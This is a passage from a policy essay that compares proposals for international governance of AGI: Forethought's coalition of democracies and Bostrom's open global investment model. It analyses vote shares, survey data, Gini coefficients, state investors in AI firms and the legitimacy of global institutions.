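If China bought all the equity on sale and its reserved shares carried votes, it would have about 24% of the votes, far above its 6.1% at the IMF and more than the other eight founders combined. If non-democratic states as a group did the same, they would have about 29%, close to their share at the IMF. These states could not block a major decision if all the founders agreed, but they could if two or three of the larger founders sided with them.

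These votes would be expensive. The largest training runs may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Forethought. If the owners of the unreserved 90% paid that much between them, each 1% would cost about $11 billion and the whole 23% about $256 billion. A rich monarchy could buy votes, while a poor democracy such as Malawi could not. *AGI and World Government* expresses reluctance to give authoritarian countries much formal power, but under its design, who gets votes depends mostly on who can pay. The project could sell non-democratic governments shares without votes, as it does to companies. It would then have to decide which governments are democratic, and researchers disagree about several large countries, including India.

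In return for voting rights, China would have to stop training large models outside the project and let inspectors check that it had stopped. The Chinese government might well think this a bad deal, since it would get only a minority stake in a body that the United States can run by itself from day to day.

### Three arguments against a global democracy

Forethought gives three arguments against letting the whole world elect the board, even though the board might govern the world. It orders them from least to most controversial.

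The least controversial argument against a global democracy is that the United States would refuse to give up so much power. If other countries insisted, it might build AGI alone, which Forethought thinks could end in something like autocracy. In February the United States voted against a UN scientific panel on AI that had no power over anyone, which supports the prediction that it would refuse. The argument shows that a global democracy is unlikely, but it is no reason to think one would be unfair.

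Forethought also argues that a global democracy would add little more moral diversity than a coalition of democracies would. It wants many moral views represented so that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful and the rest have to compromise. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while moving from a coalition with several hundred million people to a world of 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. In Forethought's view, most beings whose interests matter would be left out either way, because they are future people, animals or digital minds.

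This way of counting gives odd results. The nine founders have about 760 million people, so adding the other 7.2 billion would count for about as much as replacing one dictator with a committee of ten. Diversity also depends on who the people are. A random sample of 760 million people from the whole world would contain nearly every moral tradition, but the nine founders are all rich countries, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. And because the United States could win every ordinary vote, the views of 340 million Americans would decide most questions.

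The most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely than a coalition of democracies to choose authoritarian rule. In support, Forethought notes that 64% of people surveyed in 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the eight countries it considers most likely to join an AGI project. Those eight are the founders except New Zealand, where there was no survey.

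### Checking the survey

The numbers come from Pew Research Center interviews in 2023. Pew asked respondents whether a system in which "a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or ..." would be a good way to govern their country, and whether military rule would be, then counted everyone who approved of at least one. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives the result for all 24 countries as 31%, not 64%.

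Pew's 31% is a median, the middle value when the countries are ranked, so Sweden counts as much as India. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) includes tables that show how much the answers varied. The combined figures below for the United States and Britain come from The Independent's *Nearly one-third of Americans support autocracy, poll finds*, and those for Mexico and Brazil come from Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism*.

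| Country | Strong leader is good | Military rule is good | At least one is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 67% | 72% | 85% |
| Indonesia | 51% | 69% | 77% |
| Mexico | 50% | 58% | 71% |
| Brazil | 36% | 42% | 57% |
| Britain | 31% | 17% | 37% |
| United States | 26% | 15% | 32% |
| Sweden | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Forethought's 64% is almost certainly a population-weighted average. Weighting Pew's results by population gives between 61% and 66%, depending on how many people in countries such as Nigeria approved of both systems. India has more than 40% of the 24 countries' population, and without it the average falls to between 44% and 52%. Forethought's 31% for the eight likely members also fits a population-weighted average.

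The 64% figure counts by population, so it is fair to use when the alternative is one person, one vote, but not when the alternative is one vote per country. The median for the eight likely members is between 26% and 33%, so a typical member looks much like a typical country in the survey.

The answers are also weak evidence of how people would vote on world government. Pew Research Center asked about people's own countries, and many of those who approved of a strong leader also approved of democracy. The median share who called representative democracy a good system was 77%. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, at least 1% of people suggested replacing it in only three countries: Greece, Israel and Spain. The survey left out China, Russia and every other country without multiparty elections, so its figures don't represent the whole world.

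If such answers were a good test of who should have votes, Sweden would be a better founder than Britain or the United States. Support for a strong leader is generally much lower in richer countries, but Wike and colleagues point out that the United States, the richest country in the survey per person, has more of it than about half of the others. A comparison between countries cannot show whether money is part of the reason, but if it is, sharing AI wealth widely might reduce the danger that Forethought is worried about.

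### Counting people or counting countries

Forethought would fix each democracy's share of the vote instead of giving each person one vote. After AGI, a country might be able to grow its population very quickly by creating digital citizens or by having robots raise children from artificial wombs. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take over the project.

This solves only part of the problem, because a political party inside a member country could create millions of loyal citizens, win a national election, and take control of that country's fixed share. Each member would also need rules on who can become a voter.

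Forethought rejects one country, one vote because it gives people in small countries far too much weight. It estimates that around 100 countries would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. The number is closer to 60 among UN members, but the objection is still strong, and it also applies to Forethought's own design. If the reserved shares carry votes and India buys nothing, India has about 0.9% of the votes and the United States 52%, so an American would have about 240 times the voting weight of an Indian.

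Forethought defends the American share as necessary to get the United States to join, but admits that fixed shares could become very disproportionate. This has happened at the IMF, where Japan still has slightly more votes than China. Forethought would therefore make the whole arrangement temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

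Intelsat renegotiated its terms, but the United States was giving up part of a satellite business, whereas here it might be giving up control of the most powerful technology in the world. The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if the talks fail, and because amendments need two-thirds of the vote, the United States could keep the old terms by voting against every new proposal. A treaty that cut the American share automatically after a fixed date would be safer, because the United States would have to win support to keep its advantage.

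### Most democracies are outside

Only nine of the 87 democracies V-Dem counts would be founders. Brazil, France and Sweden would be left out, as would India, whose classification is disputed. Forethought chose the founders because they share intelligence or control part of the chip supply. It calls the result unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that a small group can agree quickly, as Intelsat's founders did, and that the realistic alternative is the United States deciding everything.

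Other democracies could join by investing, and any country with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. If the project raised $1 trillion, Brazil would have to invest more than $10 billion to get a seat. Even some founders could end up without one. If the other eight founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%.

The founders other than the United States would get their votes because they have bargaining power. Forethought suggests they form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project together, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. A deal would give the United States money, scientists and a secure supply of chips. Brazil and India also have large markets, and might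 do better by joining this coalition early than by waiting for an invitation to buy shares.

### If the United States becomes less democratic

V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal one. If the United States became an autocracy, it would keep its 52% of the votes. The draft treaty has no democracy test for members and no way to suspend them, and the United States could block any attempt to add either.

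The main protection Forethought proposes is physical. Leaders of all the founding countries would have switches to shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founding country part of the key. With a technique such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, any six of the nine parts would unlock the weights, and five or fewer would reveal nothing.

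The split key would restrain an American president more than any vote, because seizing the buildings would not be enough to get a working model. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so the protection would also depend on hardware that American soldiers could reach. Forethought thinks the United States might refuse the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. The draft treaty omits the switches, the split key and the rule on founders' consent.

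The best reply to this objection is that an autocratic president could also take control of a purely American project, or of American companies, and no other country would have a switch or part of a key. The coalition is safer than these alternatives if its safeguards are real. Otherwise it might be worse, since the allies would have given up their own projects and helped pay for the American one.

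### What outsiders would get

Countries outside the project might steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its data centres to stop it. Forethought therefore wants them to gain from the project's success, and says this would also be fairer. Clare and colleagues likewise think that sharing benefits could make a race less intense by making it less bad to lose.

A non-member in good standing would receive:

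- cheap but restricted access to the project's AI systems, and the right to trade in AI products;
- a share of the profits through the reserved 10%;
- a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable;
- a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, and members would stop trading with it in anything related to AI. Only members could buy advanced chips, for which Forethought's example is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. A non-member could use foreign AI but would struggle to build its own, so it would depend heavily on the project. Members would also decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was still in good standing, and that country might not get a vote.

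If the project made $1 trillion in profit and paid it all out, the American government would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American. The countries in good standing would share $100 billion. Because half of this would be split equally among them, Tuvalu would get about $26,000 for each of its 10,000 people, while India would get about $6 per person. Karvia, the invented dictatorship of 30 million people, would get about $450 million, or $15 for each Karvian.

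The $450 million would go to the general. Good standing depends on how a government treats the project's members, not on how it treats its own people. The promise to respect sovereignty would protect him as well. These terms make sense if the purpose is to keep countries from causing trouble, because a test of democracy or human rights would drive away the governments most likely to cause it. But the project would be paying the general not to build an AGI he could never have built. It could instead pay Karvians directly at little risk to its members, though he might block the payments.

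### When a rival wants power

A country that could build AGI itself would compare the offer with its chance of winning the race. In a simple version, it would accept if

*c* × *B* > *p* × *W*

where *B* is the value of the benefits on offer, *c* the chance that the project keeps its promise, *W* the value of winning and *p* the country's chance of doing so. For Karvia *p* is close to zero, so almost any offer is enough. Suppose that for China winning is worth 100 and the chance of it is 20%, which makes racing worth 20. An offer worth 30 that China thinks has a 50% chance of lasting is worth only 15, so China would refuse. The formula leaves out the danger of war or an AI disaster, which should make both sides more willing to settle.

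The project could offer China more money or make its promise easier to believe. More money helps less than it seems to, because the project would still only be promising to pay, and nobody could punish it for breaking that promise once its AGI was far ahead of everyone else's. Access to AI systems is also a weak offer if a country can find good ones elsewhere. Clare and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced systems is falling quickly.

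A rival in this position would ask for power it could keep, such as its own chips, a copy of the model, a veto or a switch. A rival is therefore most likely to demand power instead of money when it has a real chance of winning and little reason to trust the leader. China probably meets both conditions, since it has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and would have to trust an American majority. In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reply defends wide membership on similar grounds, arguing that countries inside the project have less reason to build frontier AI themselves.

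History gives some reason for pessimism. One reader reminded Forethought of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control. It would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat, and in 1971 it and its allies founded their own satellite network, Intersputnik, whose *Establishment Agreement* describes it as open to other governments. Two satellite networks could coexist without much harm, but two AGI projects might each neglect safety for fear of losing. China has already begun to organise its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

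The project could make its promises to China more believable without giving China a say in everything. It could put valuable assets in a neutral country in advance, for China to collect if the project broke its word. China could pause its own programme without dismantling it, so that it could start again. China could also have a veto over a few specific things, such as any use of the project's AI against its territory or armed forces. This veto would address China's main fear, while the Chinese government would still have no vote on who received the money or how the AI should treat people elsewhere.

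This kind of bargain gives the most to the countries that could do the most damage. China could get a veto. The general would get his $450 million but no vote, because he poses no threat to anyone's data centres. The Karvian farmer has nothing to bargain with, so she would get whatever the general chose to pass on.

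## Shares open to investors worldwide

Forethought would give votes only to governments and sell less than a quarter of its project to outsiders. Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and let people and governments everywhere, including in rival countries, buy shares in them. He calls this model open global investment and describes today's situation as a rough form of it. In the latest version of his paper, from August 2025, he says he doesn't have strong conviction in the model and wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

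A large part of the appeal of selling shares worldwide is speed, because stock exchanges, company law and courts already exist, whereas an international project needs a treaty. Bostrom also thinks owning shares would change how powerful people behave. A minister or billionaire in a rival country who owns part of the leading AI company would lose money if someone sabotaged it, so they would have some reason to argue against sabotage.

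### Profits and votes

In the fullest version of the model, one American company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, leads the field. The US government helps it stay ahead, for instance by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips, and promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Other governments and their citizens may buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that exist to benefit all of humanity would also own a large block. The model could also work with several competing companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the versions.

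The company could have several classes of share that all pay part of the profits but carry different numbers of votes. The votes per share in this table come from Bostrom's illustration, and the class sizes are invented.

| Class | Votes per share | Who could buy it | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI | 9% | 7.6% |
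| C | 1,000 | The same citizens, with some shares set aside for founders | 1% | 84.7% |

Class C shares make up 1% of this company and carry 85% of the votes. A 20% cap per country would therefore do little to limit a country's control unless it covered votes as well as shares. A country that bought half of Class C would have 42% of the votes while owning only 0.5% of the company. A country that owned 20% of the company through Class A shares would have 1.7% of the votes.

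### Judging countries by what they agree to

Bostrom's answer to the problem of dictatorships is to limit the high-vote shares to countries that accept the framework, whatever their form of government. China could qualify by signing, and a democracy that refused to sign would get only Class A shares. The company would not need an index of democracies to classify India, or the United States if its democracy declined further. A rival dictatorship would also have an incentive to accept safety rules, which a ban on dictatorships would remove.

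But a country with no AI industry gives up nothing by signing. The general who rules Karvia could accept every limit on training large models, since Karvia trains none, and go on jailing his critics. The framework could forbid governments from using AI to persecute people, though each extra condition would deter some of the governments whose cooperation matters most. The framework would also need a penalty, such as converting Class C shares into Class A, for countries that sign and then break the rules.

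The countries that write the framework would have a lot of power. Bostrom notes that the United States might use the right to buy Class C shares to persuade other countries to help it keep chips from its rivals. Eligibility would then depend on loyalty to Washington rather than on safe conduct.

The limit applies to citizens, so it also penalises people for their government's choices. If the general refused to sign, a Karvian dentist who opposed him and an exile who still had a Karvian passport could both buy only Class A shares.

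### Why an American project scores 0.96

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread AI wealth and influence more evenly than a project owned by the US government, even if every American had an equal stake in that project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality.

To calculate it, line up everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest, and plot the share of the project that the people counted so far own between them. If everyone owned the same amount, the line would rise steadily from 0 to 1, and the area under it would be a half. The Gini coefficient is

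*G* = 1 − 2*B*

where *B* is the area under the line. Now suppose that a fraction *p* of the world's people own the whole project in equal parts and everyone else owns nothing. The line stays at zero until it reaches the owners, then climbs straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base *p* and height 1, or *p*/2, so

*G* = 1 − *p*

Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, which gives a coefficient of 0.958, or about 0.96.

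The Gini coefficient for the world's wealth was 0.889 in 2022. There is no standard measure of share ownership worldwide, but shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares and about 35% of all wealth. Bostrom therefore estimates that the coefficient for the world's shares is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which would make ownership a little more equal than under the American project.

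The nine founding countries of Forethought's coalition have about 9.5% of the world's people. If those people owned the project equally, the coefficient would be 0.905, which is within Bostrom's range for open investment. His argument therefore counts against a purely American project but not against a nine-country project with equal shares.

Forethought's design would not give citizens of the founding countries equal stakes, because the United States would own more than three-quarters of the founders' holdings. That raises the coefficient for those holdings to about 0.94. Including the 10% reserved for countries in good standing lowers it to about 0.86, assuming every government shared its part equally among its people and excluding the 23% still for sale.

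If an open company divided a tenth of its shares equally among everyone alive, its coefficient would fall by a tenth, from about 0.91 to 0.82. That is a bigger improvement than replacing the American project with open investment would bring.

### What the Gini coefficient hides

The coefficient reduces a whole distribution to one number, and the two plans differ most at the top and the bottom. Under the American project, the 1% of the world's people with the largest stakes would be 80 million Americans, who would own 24% of the project. Under open investment, the richest 1% would probably own about half, since they own almost half of the world's wealth and an even larger part of its shares. Measured by the top 1%'s share, the American project is more equal.

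Many of the poorest people would own nothing under either plan. The Karvian farmer has no stake in an American project and no money to invest in AGI Corp. Americans who hold no shares would do worse under open investment, because they would not get the equal stake that an American project would give them.

Bostrom's model would let investors worldwide buy shares, but it would not entitle anyone to part of the wealth. Someone who buys a share at a fair price pays what it is worth, and benefits only if the price later rises or the company pays out more than investors expected. By contrast, an equal American project would give every citizen a stake for free.

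Bostrom adds that taxes on profits and dividends would spread the gains further, because governments would spend the money on services for their people. This argument is stronger for the taxes shareholders pay in their own countries than for the company's tax, which would go mainly to the United States. At the current federal rate of 21%, the US Treasury would collect $210 billion on a profit of $1 trillion before any foreign shareholder received a dividend.

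Bostrom also considers whether ownership would matter if AI created astronomical wealth. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could give every human alive about 10 solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. He does not rely on this argument, partly because people may behave differently after such a change. People would also care how their wealth compared with other people's. The farmer would get her solar systems only if someone chose to give them away.

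### States that already own shares

Foreign governments have been buying into the leading AI companies for some time. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut on record, as Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’*. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth around $1.5 trillion. GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, had invested more than $4.5 billion over three earlier funding rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at that price. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) puts the stake at about 1% of the company.

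| Investor | Country | Known stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic, about 1% |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic and xAI |
| HUMAIN, which the Saudi state fund backs | Saudi Arabia | xAI |

V-Dem, whose classification the earlier vote counts used, rates all four countries as autocracies. Singapore and the Emirates have co-led funding rounds as well as joined them. GIC (2026) says it co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, which MGX and Temasek joined. MGX helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. The Qatari fund first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and took part in both of its 2026 rounds, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles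 down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. He is the kind of investor Bostrom has in mind, a powerful foreigner who now has a financial reason to want American AI companies to do well. He is also part of a government that Emiratis cannot vote out.

Anthropic at first refused money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), but later changed its mind. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic privately ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, which cited CNBC. Anthropic probably changed its mind in large part because it needed money, since by this June it was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing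 power. A company may find it hard to keep excluding some governments on principle when its rivals accept their money.

State funds could also buy long before the public could. GIC's investment had more than tripled in value by the time ordinary investors could buy Anthropic shares on an exchange. OpenAI has not listed. According to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman has said the company won't list until it can make confident safety claims about its models, because investors' expectations could put pressure on it. For now, MGX can own part of OpenAI directly, while an accountant in Brazil can get a small stake only by buying shares in a company that has invested in it, such as SoftBank. Bostrom suggests ways to make listing easier, including special share classes, a listed holding company that owns part of a private one, and exemptions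 from some disclosure rules.

Foreign state funds have gained very few votes through their investments. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of Anthropic stock. The public buys Class A shares, whose holders together have 49.9% of the votes on most matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds the only Class F share, which earns no profit and carries the other 50.1%. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still in that company has one vote on how to use the share, and if a majority cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A trust holds one share of another class, which lets it elect most of the board. Amazon and Google own mainly Class N shares, which earn profit but normally carry no votes.

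A government that bought 1% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 0.5% of the votes. The company's prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This share structure limits autocrats' voting power by giving all outside investors almost none, so a Norwegian pension fund has no more influence per share than Abu Dhabi. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, has a similar arrangement. Before SpaceX listed, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX IPO Created a Stir as Elon Musk Tightens Grip* reported estimates that Elon Musk could control more than 80% of its votes.

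Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be spread widely. In practice, companies have let investors share in their profits without giving them votes. A large investor can still have influence, because a company that needs billions of dollars every few months has to care what its backers think.

### Votes for those who can pay

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader objects that selling control of AGI makes wealth the main qualification for power over it, ahead of wisdom or concern for other people. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under a secret American government project or a company that never sells shares to the public.

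This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers one of those alternatives. It is a weaker reply to anyone who prefers a board like the Global Fund's, where recipients have half the votes without paying for them. But no such board has ever run an AI company, and Bostrom doubts that an international body could be quick and secure enough to compete.

He also suggests that governments, churches and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, and let those people decide democratically how to use the votes. A public fund could work this way in a democracy, but in Karvia the general would run it. He could buy shares with the country's oil money, which on Leif Wenar's argument belongs to Karvians, and then collect the profits and cast the votes himself. The conduct test would not prevent this, because it covers how Karvia treats AI, not whom its investors represent. Karvians with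 savings might be unable to buy shares themselves, because dictatorships often restrict sending money abroad. A foreign charity could hold shares for Karvians, but they would have no practical way to control it.

Another reader, Wei Dai, declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid encouraging a new competitor in a dangerous race. Dai complains that the model would reward the founders and early investors who made the race worse. Bostrom replies that a society should be slow to confiscate gains people made under its existing rules, and that moral criticism may be a better response. His model is compatible with extra tax, such as another 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but not with a rate close to 100%. The Sanders bill, which would take half of each company's shares, looks like the kind of seizure he wants governments to rule out.

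Bostrom intends open investment for the period before full superintelligence, and he expects people to need new institutions once it arrives. A critic in the same discussion doubts that the owners of the most valuable company in history would let anyone replace it. Forethought's coalition has the same problem, but its treaty would at least set a date for renegotiation.

### The host government's power

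Foreign shareholders would own part of a company that has to obey American law. The United States could stop the company from releasing a model or selling it abroad, whatever the shareholders wanted. It can already review foreign investments on security grounds, block them, or allow them on condition that the investor gives up votes and access to information. It could therefore override the conduct test by barring a country that had signed the framework from voting.

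Bostrom regards the division of power between the company and the government as an advantage, because a risky model would need approval from both, whereas a government-run project would need only the government's. But a veto can only block a release, so foreign shareholders might help stop a dangerous model but could not make the United States share a useful one.

Other governments would still have some influence. They could set rules for AI products sold in their countries, sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, or, as a last resort, seize its data centres on their territory. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own AGI projects even if it owned a large stake in an American one. He claims only that owning shares might make China hurry less, and that a secret American project would give it more reason to race. Even so, a stake of a few percent in a company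 that the US government can close would give China little reason to slow down.

### Property rights under strain

Bostrom argues against a treaty because Congress can override one by passing a later statute, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. Property has stronger protection because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for what it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. His main example of a broken promise is the 1944 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill that their countries would go on cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop, and Britain then built its own bomb at great expense.

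The example also shows how limited the protection is. If Britain had owned shares in the Manhattan Project, it could have sued for their value, but a court would not have given it the bomb. Similarly, a government that the United States forced out of AGI Corp might get its money back but lose its votes and any access to the technology.

Compensation isn't certain either. Bostrom lists cases in which the United States failed to protect property rights, including the government's cancellation of promises to pay in gold during the Depression and the losses of Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War. Congress might also avoid paying by taking shares through a tax, as Sanders proposes. Sanctions laws let the president freeze foreign assets in an emergency, and in 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. If the leading company were Chinese, its foreign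 shareholders would have even weaker protection. Bostrom answers that this makes a Chinese version of the model less likely, but no less desirable if it happened.

One reader told Bostrom that President Trump had made every American promise worthless, so foreign governments would never accept the plan. Bostrom thought this was overstated, since foreigners were still buying American assets and the government could still borrow for 30 years at interest rates that were not especially high. The reader answered that investors buy American assets because they fear missing the gains, not because they trust the country. The billions that Singapore and the Gulf states have since put into AI companies fit both explanations. But these governments are on good terms with Washington, so even if they do trust the United States, that is weak evidence that China would.

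Bostrom's remaining safeguards are physical. The company could keep data centres and copies of its models in several countries. The data centres could also be built to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending them coded messages. If nine governments held keys and the machines needed four messages, any six could shut them down by not sending theirs. The United States would have to accept a switch that foreigners control, as it would in Forethought's coalition. A rival that insisted on such a switch would be relying on it more than on its shares, and this ownership model would lose much of its advantage over a treaty.

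## Legitimacy and people under non-democratic governments

Once a fund that promises money to everyone gives countries votes, it has to consider whether each government represents its people. A company that sells shares to anyone can ignore this question. Suppose the fund pays every person in the world $50 a year and gives each country a vote on its board. If a general rules Karvia, a country of 30 million people, he would cast its vote even though Karvians did not choose him and can't remove him.

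### What a dictator's vote adds

An elected government passes on, very imperfectly, what its citizens want, because they can replace it. The general votes for what he wants, so counting his vote gives him more power and gives Karvians no more say than they had before. Weighting votes by population makes this worse. With 30 million people under his rule, the general would have six times as many votes as the president of a democracy of 5 million, and he could get more by conquering a neighbour.

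He could also use the vote against the people he casts it for. The board has to decide whether to pay people through their phones or through national treasuries. Every ruler who steals would gain from using treasuries, and his subjects would lose. Dictators who disagree about many other things would therefore have a common interest in this decision.

The reply to this objection is that the general has already silenced the farmer at home, and leaving Karvia out of the vote would silence her again in a decision about her own money. The remaining governments answer to other voters. Suppose the board had to choose between cutting everyone's payment to $45 and stopping payments in the countries where delivery costs most. If those countries had no votes, nobody on the board would lose an election for choosing the second option.

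Bad governments sometimes argue for what their people need. In 2001 about a quarter of Zimbabwean adults had HIV, and patents kept treatment far too expensive for them. Robert Mugabe's government helped lead the African campaign to change this at the World Trade Organization (WTO). That November, WTO members declared that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Zimbabweans would have gained nothing if the WTO had excluded Mugabe's diplomats.

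The reply shows that the farmer needs a voice, but not that the general would speak for her. Whether he would depends on the decision. Their interests largely coincide on how much money goes to poor countries, because he can't steal money that never arrives. They conflict on how to deliver it and on when theft is bad enough to stop the payments. A fund could therefore let him vote on the size of payments but not on how they are delivered, although he would probably try to trade his vote for favours on delivery.

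### Consent of governments

Whether the fund may make such decisions at all is a question of legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means making rules and rewarding people for following them or penalizing them for not doing so. They distinguish legitimacy from justice because people disagree so much about justice that, if people supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none with which to make the world more just.

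Under international law, an institution may make decisions once states have agreed to it by treaty. By this rule the fund would admit the general, since whoever controls Karvia can sign for it. Its defenders say the rule protects weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that a government that systematically violates its people's rights is illegitimate, so when it consents, "there is no legitimacy to transfer". They argue that requiring every state to agree would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also think weak states have more to fear from powerful ones acting outside institutions than inside them.

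Counting only the consent of democracies is more plausible, but Buchanan and Keohane find gaps in that too. A poor democracy may have little real choice. In Malawi, $50 a person is something like 8% of average income, so the government could hardly refuse to join, however bad the terms. Many of the people affected also don't live in democracies. Democracies tend to be richer, so a fund that needed only their approval might answer to the people least like the farmer. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that a legitimate institution normally needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but that this is not enough.

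Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defends a modified form of state consent. He argues that states matter because they are by far the best means people have of holding large organisations to account. That reason doesn't apply where rulers don't answer to their people, so only the consent of "highly representative" states counts, and the general's signature would not add to the fund's right to decide.

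Christiano also requires negotiations to be fair, not just free of force and fraud. Ideally, bargaining power would depend on population and how much people have at stake, but in practice it depends mostly on wealth. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) admits that nobody can fully correct this yet. He suggests holding open conferences, because rich countries dislike being seen to pressure poor ones. He also suggests that poor countries form coalitions that would work like trade unions.

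He rejects majority voting among states partly because they differ so much in size and because it could impose laws that do not fit the institutions a society has built over centuries. His example is a treaty between China and Vietnam. If the two populations voted together, the Chinese would win every time. If each country had equal weight, one Vietnamese vote would count as much as about 14 Chinese votes. Both are one-party states, so here he seems to protect societies whatever their form of government, which is hard to reconcile with his view that only representative states can give valid consent.

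The right to refuse also has limits. Christiano holds that some aims, including relieving severe poverty, are morally mandatory. A state may reject a particular plan if it has reasonable doubts and proposes an alternative. If it refuses only to avoid paying its share, other states may pressure it, and perhaps coerce it. They could therefore press the general to let payments through if he blocked them because he couldn't take a cut, or press the United States if it refused to contribute simply to keep the money. But because nine-tenths of the money from equal payments would go to people above the $3-a-day line, an American government could reasonably answer that it would join a fund for the poorest instead.

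Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, doubts that fair agreement makes such bodies legitimate. Martí (2016) explains in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order* that Lefkowitz thinks people in different countries do not depend on each other enough to be owed a common legal order, though an institution can earn some legitimacy through good results. On this view, a fund that reliably paid the farmer would have some right to operate, whoever sat on its board. David Álvarez, another contributor to the symposium, argues that individuals may take their claims directly to global institutions when their own states fail them. The farmer could then complain to the fund about a missing payment without going through the general.

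### Whether such a body can be democratic

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl thought it was a mistake to seek democracy in international organizations. His 1999 essay *Can international organizations be democratic?* argues that they cannot be, because voters in established democracies already have little control over foreign policy and international bodies are a further step removed from them. He preferred to describe these bodies as systems of bargaining between officials. The economist James Tobin found this convincing. In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, he points out that member countries usually differ vastly in population and are not all democracies, so it is unclear what democratic government of such a body would mean.

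If Dahl is right, the fund would be undemocratic whether or not it admitted the general. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether to admit non-democratic governments, and the founders would have to defend their choice on other grounds, such as whether the money arrives and how much control voters lose. The argument also makes the farmer's position look closer to a Norwegian voter's, since the Norwegian has almost no influence on the fund either. But the Norwegian can read about the fund in a free newspaper and help vote out a government that mismanages it.

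### Judging the fund by its conduct

Buchanan and Keohane agree that global democracy is out of reach for now, since no worldwide public debates common problems and accepts common procedures. They propose instead a standard based mainly on how an institution behaves. The standard requires the consent of democracies and includes several other tests, some of which would be difficult for a fund that pays everyone equally to meet.

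- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A fund would be in danger of failing if it knowingly kept paying a treasury that used the money to torture people.
- *Comparative benefit.* No feasible alternative should do much more good. Paying only the poorest tenth of humanity would give each of them ten times as much, so the founders would need a reason for equal payments. They might say that everyone owns part of the fund.
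- *Integrity.* The institution must not depart grossly from its own rules and aims. A fund that promised equal payments and let the general keep 60% of Karvia's would fail.
- *Openness to challenge.* Outsiders must be able to find out what the institution does and to dispute its goals and whom it answers to.

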